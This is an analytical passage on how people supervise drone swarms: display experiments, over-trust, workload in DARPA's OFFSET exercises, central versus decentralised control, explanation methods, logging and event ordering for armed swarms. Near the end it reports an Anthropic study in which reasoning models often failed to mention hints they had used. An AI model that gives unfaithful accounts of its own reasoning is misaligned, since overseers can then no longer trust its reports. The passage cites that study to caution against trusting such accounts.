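In a 2020 experiment, Roundtree and colleagues had 56 people each supervise four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best site within 500 metres, much as a honeybee colony chooses a nest, then move there and repeat the search from its new base. A group committed to a site once 30% of its drones favoured it, and moved there once half of them did. The operator could increase support for a site by ten drones at a time, tell a group to drop a site, or order it to move to a site it had committed to.

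The researchers compared two decision models. With the consensus model, the drones could choose a site themselves, although the operator could influence them. With the baseline model, the drones only searched for and assessed sites, and the operator had to build up support and make the final choice.

There were also two displays. One showed all 800 drones as moving symbols, coloured by what each drone was doing. The other showed each group as a rectangle with four quadrants, one for each stage of the decision, and a quadrant grew brighter as more drones reached that stage. On both displays, the operator could open small windows with exact numbers.

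| Display | Who makes the final choice | Best site chosen | Minutes per decision | All questions answered correctly | Questions about the future answered correctly | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual drones | The drones | 75.0% | 4.3 | 65% | 65% | 62 |
| Individual drones | The operator | 75.3% | 5.7 | 68% | 52% | 60 |
| Whole groups | The drones | 88.4% | 4.0 | 90% | 90% | 57 |
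| Whole groups | The operator | 92.9% | 5.3 | 87% | 77% | 51 |

Earlier tests had favoured the consensus model and the group display, so the researchers expected the two together to do best. That pairing produced the fastest decisions and the best answers about the future. But people using the group display chose the best site more often when they had to decide themselves, and they found the work less mentally demanding.

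No combination was best on every measure, because each feature that helped in one way did harm in another. Drones that decide for themselves do not have to wait for a busy operator, and they are easier to predict because they tend towards the best site. But an operator who only supervises can let a poor choice pass or interfere with a good one. With the consensus model, people more often told a group to drop the best site. Requiring the operator to choose kept people involved but added about 80 seconds to each decision. With the group display, operators did not have to watch 800 moving symbols, but they also could not see the streams of drones that showed which site was gaining support, so they relied more on the windows.

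The difference between the displays is less certain than it appears in the table. All users of the individual display were at Oregon State University and all users of the group display were at Vanderbilt University, so the two sets of people may have differed in other ways. Two-thirds of the questions were also about numbers shown in the windows, which users of the group display consulted more. Everyone used the consensus model before the baseline model, so practice may have improved their results with the baseline.

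Choosing the wrong site in this task also rarely meant choosing a bad one. Sites were worth between 67 and 100 points, and the chosen sites averaged between 89 and 93 in all four combinations. The second-best site is good enough for a nest, but if a swarm is looking for a military target, the next-best match could be a civilian vehicle.

### How much should the screen show?

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether an operator should see individual robots. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), a review of 55 papers, describes a test in which 100 people compared two pictures of 50 drones. A heat map of the swarm's density did better on usability and acceptance than a picture with a black dot for each drone. But Roundtree and colleagues cite research in which abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when people had to steer a swarm towards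 some places and away from others. Abstract displays did as well or better when people had to recognise the swarm's overall structure, or when bandwidth varied.

These results are compatible if the best display depends on what the operator needs to know. A heat map helps an operator judge coverage. An operator needs to see individual drones to find a faulty one or to learn which one is about to attack. A display for an armed swarm would therefore have to offer both views, and operators would need time to switch between them.

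Offering everything at once has its own cost. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs, each pair directing nine real robots from tablets. They had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal, for a maximum of eight points. Every pair played four times, once in each "transparency mode":

- The tablets gave no information about the robots' status.
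- Labels and arrows appeared on the robots themselves, in the centre of the view.
- Panels and a text log appeared around the edges.
- Both kinds of information appeared together.

Most students ranked the last mode first, and they rated it highest for understanding what their partner was doing. But they rated either kind of information alone higher for understanding the robots, and they trusted the system most when they had only the panels at the edges. Scores did not differ significantly between the modes. They rose with practice, which may have hidden an effect, and nine pairs are too few to reveal a small one. Still, the students' preference for more information does not show that it made them better supervisors.

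A stronger warning comes from a 2021 paper by Ankit Agrawal and Jane Cleland-Huang, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They showed people 90-second recordings of simulated searches in which several drones reported what they had detected and how they were responding. They analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each saw one recording, and from seven people with drone experience, who each saw all five.

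In two of the recordings, one drone found a person while another reported mist that was not there. When short notices beside the drones gave only the event and the response, 64% of the online workers understood both drones' actions. When a larger box added details, such as changes in speed and height, 48% did. With 78 people spread over five recordings, this gap could be due to chance. The short notices did not make the task feel easier. The median workload rating was 86 out of 100 with them and 84.5 with the details.

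The number of simultaneous events seems to have mattered more than the wording. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the online workers checked its video or said they wanted to. In two recordings where two drones reported events, only about 20% said they had watched both videos. One participant complained that there was "so much going on at once" with four drones on the screen. If two events are enough to keep most people from checking both videos, a swarm that reports dozens will probably need software to choose which ones a person sees.

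Agrawal and Cleland-Huang used such a filter in their display, which gave a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold. This reduces clutter, but it hides the details when a drone is confident and wrong. In the recording with short notices, the drone that falsely detected mist had high confidence, so the display left out the details that might have made someone doubt the detection.

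### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust, which researchers often call automation bias, is the tendency to accept what a machine reports even when there is evidence against it. In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced participants believed the object was a person. The online workers answered 23% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% in a recording where a single drone correctly recognised mist.

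The paper concludes that the explanations made over-trust worse, but it cannot show this because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. It does show that an explanation can fail to protect people from a mistake. The detailed box contained video frames that supported the drone's decision, and a few online workers looked at those instead of the live video. An operator who does this is checking the drone's decision against evidence selected by its own software.

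People can also trust a swarm too little. Steane and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to judge a swarm by its physical characteristics rather than its performance, partly because they cannot easily tell how well it is doing. Wind may make a swarm look disorderly even though it is still doing its job, and an operator who loses confidence may then intervene needlessly.

To catch a swarm's errors, operators need information that distinguishes them from correct identifications, such as how many drones saw an object independently, and enough time to use it. Making operators more suspicious would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a swarm identifies 100 objects and gets 95 right. An operator who accepts everything lets five errors through. A suspicious operator who rejects 20 identifications without being able to tell which are wrong will, on average, reject one error and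 19 correct identifications. Four errors still get through, and a fifth of the correct identifications are lost.

For the same reason, a questionnaire about how much people trust a swarm does not show whether their trust is justified. The students in Patel and colleagues' study trusted one display more than the others but did not score significantly more points with it. A better test would compare how often people accept a swarm's correct reports with how often they accept its false ones.

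### When an operator should wait

Even an operator who notices that a swarm is off course can make things worse by reacting too soon, because the robots need time to adjust to one another after a command or a disturbance. Researchers call the benefit of leaving them alone during this time neglect benevolence.

For example, three drones in a line have just flown around a tower, and their headings are now 10, 20 and 60 degrees. Each drone repeatedly adjusts its heading towards those of its neighbours, using the averaging rule from the earlier example of three robots estimating a distance. Left alone, they will settle on the average of their headings, 30 degrees, which is what their route requires.

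After one round, the headings are 13, 29 and 48 degrees. The third drone looks badly off course, so the operator orders it to 30 and lets the drones continue. The three headings now average (13 + 29 + 30) / 3 = 24 degrees, so the group settles on the wrong course. The third drone's high heading had been balancing the first drone's low one, and the order removed that balance. If the operator waits until the eleventh round, the headings are 29.5, 30 and 30.5. The same order then moves the average by less than 0.2 degrees, but the correction is no longer needed.

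Larger groups can take much longer to agree. With ten drones in a line, the same rule eventually removes only about 3% of the remaining disagreement each round, compared with 30% for three. The operator cannot see this from the drones' positions and may mistake slow progress for a fault.

A display can help people judge when to act. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which a communication delay made a simulated swarm harder to control. When a display predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead, people working with the delay did as well as people who had no delay. The prediction depends on the accuracy of the underlying model, so it may fail in the unfamiliar conditions where an operator most needs it.

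Operators sometimes need to intervene rather than wait. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people guided a swarm through various environments. They had to intervene where there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but performance fell when they took too much control and never gave the automatic behaviour a chance to work. In another experiment, on choosing the best of several sites, light control worked best when the information about the sites was reliable, and heavy control when it was inaccurate or incomplete.

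Human-on-the-loop supervision depends on a person stepping in when something looks wrong. But a swarm may look most wrong just after a change, when steering it can do the most harm. The drones can obey an order to hold fire without first agreeing on a heading, so designers could keep the command to stop an attack separate from the controls that steer the group. An operator who is unsure could then block the attack and still let the swarm settle.

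### Workload with a hundred vehicles

The best evidence from real machines comes from DARPA's OFFSET exercises. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the people who commanded a swarm of ground and aerial vehicles at US Army urban training sites. Adams and her colleagues belonged to the team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, that had developed the swarm.

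According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commanders selected a "play" and made small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football. They did not steer individual vehicles. Every ten minutes they reported their workload, stress and fatigue. The final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one particularly demanding exercise lasting several days, the commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time.

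In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. If each spell lasted three minutes and overload took up 3% of the time, a spell would occur about every 100 minutes. The timing of these spells matters, because three minutes of overload while the vehicles drive to their starting positions may do no harm, but three minutes during an attack could include every decision that needed a human.

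A person with a comfortable workload may still misunderstand the situation. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, the recording in which a drone mistook an object for a person had the lowest median workload of the five, 66 out of 100. People who accepted the drone's mistake presumably saw no problem to work on.

A claim that one person can control 100 or 200 vehicles means little without a list of who else was working. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles on a team in the OFFSET programme: a swarm commander, who planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm; a swarm operator; an engineer who looked after the swarm's health; a field operations officer; and field support staff. Some of these jobs existed because of the exercises' safety rules and the vehicles' short battery life, so an army might need fewer people.

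The number of vehicles can also change during a mission, as drones fail, join or are shot down. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect workload in two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated flock in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones that stayed the same size or changed by two from clip to clip. In the second, 18 people saw flocks of 8 to 24 that changed by up to 16.

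Small changes in flock size had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. People tended to rate their workload higher after a small reduction, and lower after a small increase, than when they had just seen a flock of the same size. A commander whose swarm is losing drones two at a time may therefore feel little relief, although there are fewer to watch. When the number changed by eight, these differences in workload faded, while accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions.

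Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental "reset", and suggest that designers could use large changes deliberately to clear leftover workload. That goes beyond their evidence. Their third hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. They also report averages without significance tests, and some participants described large increases as stressful. Startling an operator in combat on this basis would be risky.

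The study supports earlier findings that people struggle more as they have to watch more individual robots. It also raises the possibility that workload depends on how many robots there were a moment ago, in which case the usual question of how many robots one person can manage has no single answer. Most earlier experiments kept the size of the swarm fixed. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could detect a missing drone automatically, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems.

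### Does oversight require central control?

Some specialists argue that dangerous missions should not use leaderless groups because they are hard to follow. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) review the options for missions in which failure could lead to deaths. They work at the German Aerospace Center and approach the question from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

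Their main argument is that an operator can deal with one central decision-maker more easily than with a hundred local ones. A central program uses information about the whole mission, so it can produce an explanation that covers the whole group. It can also respond the same way to the same inputs, which makes it easier to test beforehand and to reconstruct what happened afterwards. They argue that people cannot follow a decentralised swarm's combined behaviour well enough to correct it as it happens, and that requiring human approval at each step is virtually impossible. Operators could still set limits before the mission or review the swarm's actions periodically.

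Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate decentralised control above central control for fault tolerance and robust communications, even when the central system has backups. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that central control, with backup command centres and a mesh network, will "outperform alternatives across all metrics". Their ratings summarise what they regard as the consensus in earlier studies, not the results of a new experiment.

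| Measure | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium, with backups | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
| Ease of involving people | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robust communications | Medium, with backups | High | High |

The case for decentralised control rests on the two measures where it does better than central control, and an enemy will target both. Backup command centres help if one is destroyed, but not if jamming cuts the drones off from all of them. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich reply that robust communications cannot make up for poor oversight when the consequences of failure are severe. This is a judgement about priorities, and a commander whose troops depend on the swarm might disagree.

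The two sides' designs are more alike than their labels. To make central control more resilient, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich propose delegating some decisions and letting each robot act alone within broad instructions. This is hard to distinguish from the hybrid in their table, where a central program coordinates the mission and the robots handle local behaviour. When the link fails, people lose little oversight if the robots can choose only their routes, but more if they can also choose targets. A central computer does not restore that oversight if nobody can reach it.

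Central control does not keep an operator attentive either. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich acknowledge that people who passively monitor a reliable system for a long time tend to lose concentration, yet must act quickly when a problem suddenly arises. They recommend giving the operator a more active role. The experiment with 800 drones offers some support, since people using the group display made better choices when they had to decide themselves. No central program chose for the drones, so a person can make a decision while the swarm still coordinates much of its other work locally.

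High-stakes use of a swarm requires some way to keep the most dangerous decisions with a person who can understand them, but a central computer need not direct every movement. If communications fail, the swarm can preserve this arrangement only by abandoning the attack or staying within limits that a person set beforehand. Either option sacrifices some of the resilience that makes decentralised control attractive to armed forces.

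### What volunteers can show about combat

Participants in the laboratory experiments moved objects, chose sites, watched searches or looked for a missing drone. None were asked to approve an attack, no enemy tried to deceive them, and their mistakes hurt nobody. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang paid their online workers two dollars for about 13 minutes. Both these workers and the experienced participants watched recordings, so they could not intervene.

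These differences push the results in different directions. Trained soldiers who know their equipment would probably outperform students who learned an interface that morning, but fear, lack of sleep and enemy deception would probably make soldiers do worse. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to performance in combat. Comparisons within an experiment may carry over better. For example, people checked fewer videos when two events happened together, and there is little reason to expect combat to give them more time to check.

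The OFFSET exercises came closer, with trained commanders and real vehicles, sometimes in difficult heat and wind. But they took place at training sites, and the researchers who measured the commanders' workload belonged to the team whose system the commanders were using. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

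In a more relevant trial, researchers would give trained operators a large swarm, jam some of its links and mix false detections with real ones. They would then count the wrong attacks the operators stopped and the correct ones they blocked, and time each decision.

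## Can a swarm explain its decisions?

Software has to piece together an explanation of a swarm's behaviour from what many robots report. An operator needs that explanation within seconds, while an engineer can spend weeks finding out what a trained neural network responds to. An investigator has only the records that survive the flight.

### Explanations during a mission

Hepworth and colleagues proposed a "human-swarm-teaming transparency and trust architecture", or HST3. In this framework, transparency contributes to the operator's situational awareness, which is necessary for effective, trustworthy teamwork. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes a new model for military human-robot interaction, places HST3 among frameworks that build on situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Under that older model, a machine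 should show its operator what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next.

Frameworks like these specify what kinds of information to supply, but a designer must still decide how to explain a hundred drones' decisions to one person. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021) built and tested software for this step, described in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence). In their design, each drone produces raw explanations, and a separate program, the assistant agent, edits them for the operator.

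A drone sends an explanation only when its beliefs or its plans have changed enough. For beliefs, the measure is a simple count:

change = number of beliefs that are new + number of old beliefs that have gone

For example, suppose a delivery drone believed that package 1 was waiting and its route was clear. It now believes that package 1 has gone and the route is still clear. One belief has appeared and one has disappeared, so the change is 2. If the designer set the threshold at 1, the drone sends an explanation.

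When the change disrupts its plan, the drone sends a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for doing one thing instead of another. It might report that it is heading for package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has already delivered package 1. Research on how people explain things to one another suggests that this form suits surprising events, because people usually want to know why what they expected did not happen.

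The assistant agent receives explanations from every drone, so it can spot contradictions and add facts that a single drone could not know. It then filters the explanations. A static filter drops every explanation below a fixed priority. An adaptive filter responds to the number of explanations waiting. When that number passes a low threshold, the filter cuts the "instead of" part from contrastive explanations. Above a middle threshold, it reduces the number of explanations, and above a high one it does both.

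Mualla and colleagues showed videos of simulated deliveries to 90 volunteers in three groups of 30. One group received plain explanations through the static filter, another received them through the adaptive filter, and the third received both plain and contrastive explanations through the adaptive filter. The last video showed ten drones, 27 packages and nine abnormal events in 95 seconds. The groups differed significantly in how overwhelming they found the ten drones, how well they felt they understood the system, and whether they thought the explanations had enough detail. They did not differ significantly in their confidence in the system or in how reliable they thought it was.

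The way software filters and words explanations can therefore change how well people feel they understand a group of drones. Those ratings do not measure whether people would notice a false explanation. The design also needs a reliable network between the drones and the assistant agent. Under jamming, the assistant would receive messages from only some of the drones, and the operator might not notice that its overview was incomplete. The adaptive filter also removes the "instead of" part when explanations pile up, which in combat is likely to be when the operator faces the most surprises.

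### Summaries that are false of some robots

Of the twelve drones that suddenly turned east, nine are going to inspect a heat source, two are flying around a power line, and one has a low battery and is heading for a charging point. The explanation "Twelve drones moving east to inspect a heat source" is short and easy to understand, but it is wrong about three of them. If the operator cancels the inspection, nine drones turn back and the other three keep going, so they appear to be disobeying the order.

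Averages can mislead in the same way. If nine drones are 95% confident that an object is a military truck and three are 35% confident, their average confidence is 80%. An operator who sees only the average will miss the disagreement, which should have prompted a second look. A summary can even be wrong about every robot. If six drones pass north of a village and six pass south of it, their average course runs straight through the village.

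Software could group the drones by reason and give a count for each: nine for the heat source, two for the power line, one for its battery. This takes little longer to read and shows how many robots contributed to a decision, which the specialists surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues often asked about. A swarm with fifty different reasons would need further filtering, and the software should then rank exceptions by what is at stake, so that one drone about to attack appears first even if the other 99 are searching.

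Longo recommends that displays show conflicting data and the limits of a model's confidence instead of merging them into one score or colour. He also warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a screen full of scores and reasons satisfies a formal requirement but gives operators no real way to check or correct a classification. An operator who reads that an object is an 85% match needs to be able to see the image that the score is based on and to block the attack.

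Soldiers and civilians near a swarm usually have no screen, so they can judge it only by its appearance, sound and movements. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran the same behavioural programs on tabletop robots, small drones and human-sized mobile robots in public performances. Fifty-four audience members filled in questionnaires, and their impressions of meaning, hostility and comfort differed between the three swarms. The swarms also differed in appearance, staging and sound, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences. The results suggest that a swarm can run its program correctly and still give onlookers the wrong idea of what it is doing.

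### How to divide the credit

The drones in the delivery test could give reasons because their programs stored beliefs and intentions in a form that translates easily into words. A neural network doesn't store them in such a form, so an engineer has to infer its reasons from how its output changes with its inputs. Feature attribution does this by scoring how much each input contributed to the output.

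A popular version is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's result among its players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to that result, averaged over every order in which the players could join the group.

In a simple example, drone A maps 4 square kilometres alone and drone B maps 2. Together they map 10, because each relays data for the other. If A joins first, it adds 4 and B adds 6. If B joins first, it adds 2 and A adds 8. A's Shapley value is 6, the average of 4 and 8, and B's is 4, the average of 6 and 2. The two values add up to the 10 square kilometres that the drones map together.

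For *n* players, the value of player *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs through every subset of the other players, including the empty one, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the result it achieves. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before player *i*, and the second is what *i* then adds.

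The calculation quickly becomes too large as robots are added. Each of 20 robots can be either in or out of a subset, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Calculating exact credit requires the mission result for every subset. If a simulated mission takes one second, running them all takes about 12 days. With 30 robots, it takes 34 years. Engineers therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of joining orders. If missions involve chance, they also have to simulate each subset many times.

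An investigator may want to know what would have prevented an attack, and even an exact value can fail to show this because it divides the outcome fairly among contributors. If five drones report the same truck and any one report is enough to trigger an attack, each drone gets a fifth of the credit, even though removing any single drone would not have prevented the attack.

### Probing a learned policy

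SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, treats a network's inputs as the players and its output as the result to divide among them. An engineer cannot simply remove an input from a trained network, so SHAP typically replaces it with values from other recorded situations and measures how the output changes.

Mi and colleagues applied SHAP to the simulated predators and prey they had trained with simple rewards. They used observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps, with 100 background samples to stand in for missing inputs. The nearest predator's position had the most influence on how a prey animal turned. No input had much influence on how hard it accelerated.

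SHAP also gave different scores to the two coordinates of a predator's position, although the simulated world was the same in every direction. Mi and colleagues suspect that the training data favoured some directions and that the score for an input depends on the situation. Someone who took the scores literally might conclude that the prey responded more to a predator's position along one axis than along the other.

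Because an influential input may merely accompany the true cause, the team also retrained the prey without selected inputs and tested the results with 20 random seeds. Prey that could not observe their neighbours' headings still learned to align and move as a group, but those that could not observe relative positions showed no coordination. Alignment can therefore arise without information about headings, though an observer might reasonably have assumed that the prey copied their neighbours' headings, as Reynolds's simulated birds did.

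However, retraining produces a new network. It shows that prey can learn to align without seeing headings, but it does not prove that the original network ignored them. The team avoided this problem in another test by fixing the trained prey's acceleration at its maximum. The prey still formed compact groups, so the groups did not depend on control over acceleration.

Neither method explains how one animal's turns produce a pattern for the whole group. For this, Mi and colleagues developed the Agent Response Map:

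1. The software takes the positions of all the robots at one moment.
2. It places a virtual robot at a point in the area. The real robots cannot detect it, so they do not react.
3. It works out what a robot at that point would observe and feeds this into the trained network.
4. It colours the point according to the network's output, then repeats the process across the whole area.

In the pursuit task, the map showed how sharply a prey animal would turn at each location. The colours changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides an area according to which predator is nearest. On a boundary, the two nearest predators are equally far away. Prey on opposite sides of a boundary turned in different directions, moved to it and then travelled along it. When the predators moved, the boundary shifted and the prey followed it.

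The team checked this by measuring how far the prey were from the boundary. The distance settled at about 0.05 in the simulation's units, compared with about 0.10 for three models with hand-written flocking rules. After the predators had moved and stopped again, the prey returned to the boundary within 30 seconds. A plausible reason for the herding is that animals that each head for the same line end up close together, even though they were not rewarded for gathering.

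In shape assembly, robots had to fill a star or a letter B. On the map, the empty centre of the shape had the highest value at first, and the peak moved towards the edge as robots filled the middle. But this map used the output of the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training and does not steer the robots. The robots' movements were consistent with their own networks responding to the places the critic rated highly, but the map cannot confirm that they did.

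These results are a long way from explaining a weapon's decisions. The simulated prey received the exact relative positions of the animals they could observe, whereas an armed drone may rely on camera images. To map that drone's responses, engineers would have to generate a realistic image for every point and viewing angle. If its network also used memory or messages, they would have to invent a plausible history and set of messages for the virtual drone. Someone would also have to recognise the pattern on the map, which could be a shape that has no name, unlike the Voronoi boundaries that mathematicians already know.

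Both tasks also concerned where to move, which is unlike telling a military truck from an ambulance. An engineer could understand why a swarm surrounds a vehicle without knowing why its recognition software classified the vehicle as a target. Mi and colleagues did not test whether the map helps people supervise robots or predict their actions.

### What each drone has to record

An investigator cannot probe the network in the same way without knowing what each drone observed. Longo considers traceability essential for telling software failures from procedural ones. He recommends linking explanations to records of where data came from, how software transformed it and which version of a model was running. In a swarm, each drone therefore has to keep several kinds of records.

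| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor data behind each detection | Whether the drone misread what was in front of it |
| Messages sent and received, with the original source of each report | Who influenced whom, and whether one sighting came back as several |
| Estimates before and after each update | Which report pushed an object over the threshold for a target |
| Tasks accepted and rejected, with any random numbers drawn | Why this drone took the job |
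| Software version, learned policy and settings | Which program to rerun |
| Orders received from the operator | Whether a recall arrived in time |
| Position, clock reading and likely error of both | Where and when each event took place |

With these records, engineers can replay a decision and change one thing at a time. If a drone attacked after receiving a report from a neighbour, they can rerun its software without that report. If the drone no longer attacks, the report made a difference. The replay is reliable only if the records are complete, because a single missing random number could make the rerun differ from the original events.

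Storage is seldom the main obstacle. A drone that receives ten messages a second from each of six neighbours, at 100 bytes per message, collects about 22 megabytes in an hour. Video at 5 megabits per second adds about 2.3 gigabytes. Both fit easily on a small memory card, although the drone cannot send that much video over a crowded radio network.

The records must also resist tampering. Engineers can attach to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match unless they also recalculate that entry's code and every later one, and copies of recent codes on other drones would expose the recalculation. Longo cites proposals for "ethical black boxes", which use secure logs of this general kind to reconstruct a robot's behaviour. Such a log can reveal later changes, but it cannot correct errors in what a sensor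 originally recorded.

### Which event came first?

Records from separate drones may not reveal the order of events. For example, drone 8 might detect people beside a truck at 14:02:07.25 by its own clock, and drone 3 might begin attacking the truck at 14:02:07.30 by its own. The detection appears to come 0.05 seconds before the attack. But if each clock can gain or lose ten millionths of a second every second, two clocks can differ by 0.07 seconds after an hour, so the attack may have begun first. Satellite signals normally keep clocks much closer than this, but an enemy may jam the signals.

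In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that does not depend on clocks. Events on the same machine keep the order in which they happened there, and a message is always sent before it is received. A chain of these steps also establishes order. If drone 8 sent a warning after its detection, and drone 3 logged the warning before it attacked, the detection certainly came before the attack. If no chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent, and nobody can tell from the logs which came first without accurate clocks.

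This matters less for some questions than for others. If no chain of messages led from drone 8's detection to drone 3's attack, drone 3 never received a warning and so cannot have ignored one. But to judge whether better communication could have saved the people beside the truck, an investigator still needs to know whether the detection or the attack came first, and by how long.

Lamport also described a way to number events. Each machine keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches the number to its messages. A machine that receives a message sets its own counter higher than the number in the message. An event that influenced another through messages then always has the lower number. A lower number does not prove influence, though, because a drone that has recorded few events also has a low count. A later refinement, the vector clock, gives each drone a separate counter for every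 member of the swarm, which shows whether a chain connects two events. With 100 drones and four bytes per counter, it adds 400 bytes to every message.

All these methods miss the ways drones influence each other without sending messages. If drone 3 swerves because it sees drone 8 swerve, the investigator has to find the link in drone 3's camera data, which the drone may not have kept.

Program step counts can't reliably replace a clock either. Imran and colleagues staged one pattern in which robots repeatedly moved outwards and back. Each cycle took about 158 steps on both the drones and the human-sized robots, but it lasted 26.9 seconds on the drones and 7.6 seconds on the larger robots because their controllers ran at different speeds. An investigator who lined up their logs by step number would match events that happened many seconds apart.

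### When the drone is gone

When a one-way attack drone hits its target, it destroys any records stored only on board, so the drone whose decision matters most is the most likely to leave no log. Its neighbours may still have the messages it sent. These could show that it reported a truck with 82% confidence, but not the image it based that figure on.

A drone can reduce the loss of key records by copying them to other drones before it attacks. If it sends its last image and the reasons for its decision to two neighbours, and each neighbour has an independent 30% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both copies is 9%. But losses in combat are often not independent, since one explosion can destroy drones that are close together. Copying also requires a radio link, which jamming may cut, and transmissions can reveal a drone's position.

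An army may also want to keep records out of enemy hands. A captured log could contain target images, software details and the positions of friendly troops. Encryption helps, but a designer worried about capture may prefer a drone that erases its memory. Erasure protects the mission but deprives investigators of evidence, so somebody has to decide before the flight which records must survive.

### Explanations from language models

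A language model can turn logs into a readable paragraph, and it can turn a spoken order into instructions, as some bids in the Orchestrator challenge propose. Whether its account of the swarm's behaviour matches the real cause depends on the model's role.

In *GenSwarm* (2025), Ji, Chen and colleagues used language models to write control programs for groups of robots from instructions in ordinary language. They list readability as an advantage, because a person can inspect the code the robots run. This code partly determines what the robots do, so an engineer can check it without relying on the model's description of it. Readable code does not guarantee predictable group behaviour, since even Reynolds's three short rules can produce surprising flocks.

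A model that describes a swarm from its logs is in a weaker position, because it did not make the drones' decisions and has only the records it is given. If the records include a heat source in the east and twelve drones turning east, the model could easily write that the drones turned to inspect the heat source. That explanation would seem just as plausible if three of them had turned for other reasons.

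Language models do not always explain their own decisions faithfully either. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer, then checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows why a convincing explanation is not enough evidence of what caused a decision.

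Summaries can also bring back double counting. A summary that turned one drone's sighting into "several drones confirmed" would be worse than no summary, because it would give the operator a reason to stop checking.

Designers can limit a model's freedom by making it attach a log entry to every claim or use fixed sentence patterns. *Meaningful Human Command* points to work on formal languages for people and robots, such as JSwarm, and on shared definitions that let information flow both ways. A fixed sentence such as "Drone 3 turned because it received report 41 from drone 8" is less pleasant to read than free text, but an investigator can look up report 41.

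Even a correct reference shows only that the report existed. Engineers can test whether the report caused the turn by replaying the turn without it. They could also test the model on hundreds of simulated turns with known causes, deleting the decisive entry from some of the logs and asking the model to explain each turn. For the incomplete logs, the correct answer would be that the cause is unknown.

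## Can a swarm's behaviour be predicted before it is used?

A commander has to approve a flight before there are any logs of it. Engineers can predict the swarm's behaviour using equations, simulations, test flights or a computer search through everything a model of the swarm could do. These methods study either a simplified swarm or a real one in easier conditions than those of war, so the predictions become less reliable the more the actual swarm and conditions differ from those studied.

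### Equations for the whole group

Suppose each of a hundred drones is either searching or inspecting something it has found. Every second, a searching drone has a 2% chance of finding something to inspect, and an inspecting drone has an 8% chance of finishing and going back to searching. Nobody can say what drone 7 will be doing in a minute, but the average numbers follow a simple rule:

change in searching drones per second = 0.08 × inspecting drones − 0.02 × searching drones

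If all hundred drones start by searching, an average of two leave in the first second. In the next second, 1.96 leave and 0.16 return, so 96.2 are searching. The average levels off at 80, where 1.6 drones leave and 1.6 return every second. The actual number will typically differ from 80 by about 4 if the drones switch independently.

*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* gives a general method for modelling a swarm. The engineer draws a diagram of the states a robot can be in, with an arrow for each possible change, then writes one equation per state with a term for each arrow into or out of it. The engineer can group wandering, detecting objects and avoiding obstacles into one "searching" state or give each its own state.

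Combining states makes the equations easier to solve but can hide the effects of crowding. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) gives collision avoidance its own states, because robots are not working while they dodge one another. In its equations, doubling the swarm roughly quadruples the number of encounters. Equations with fixed percentages, like those in the example, would not capture this effect.

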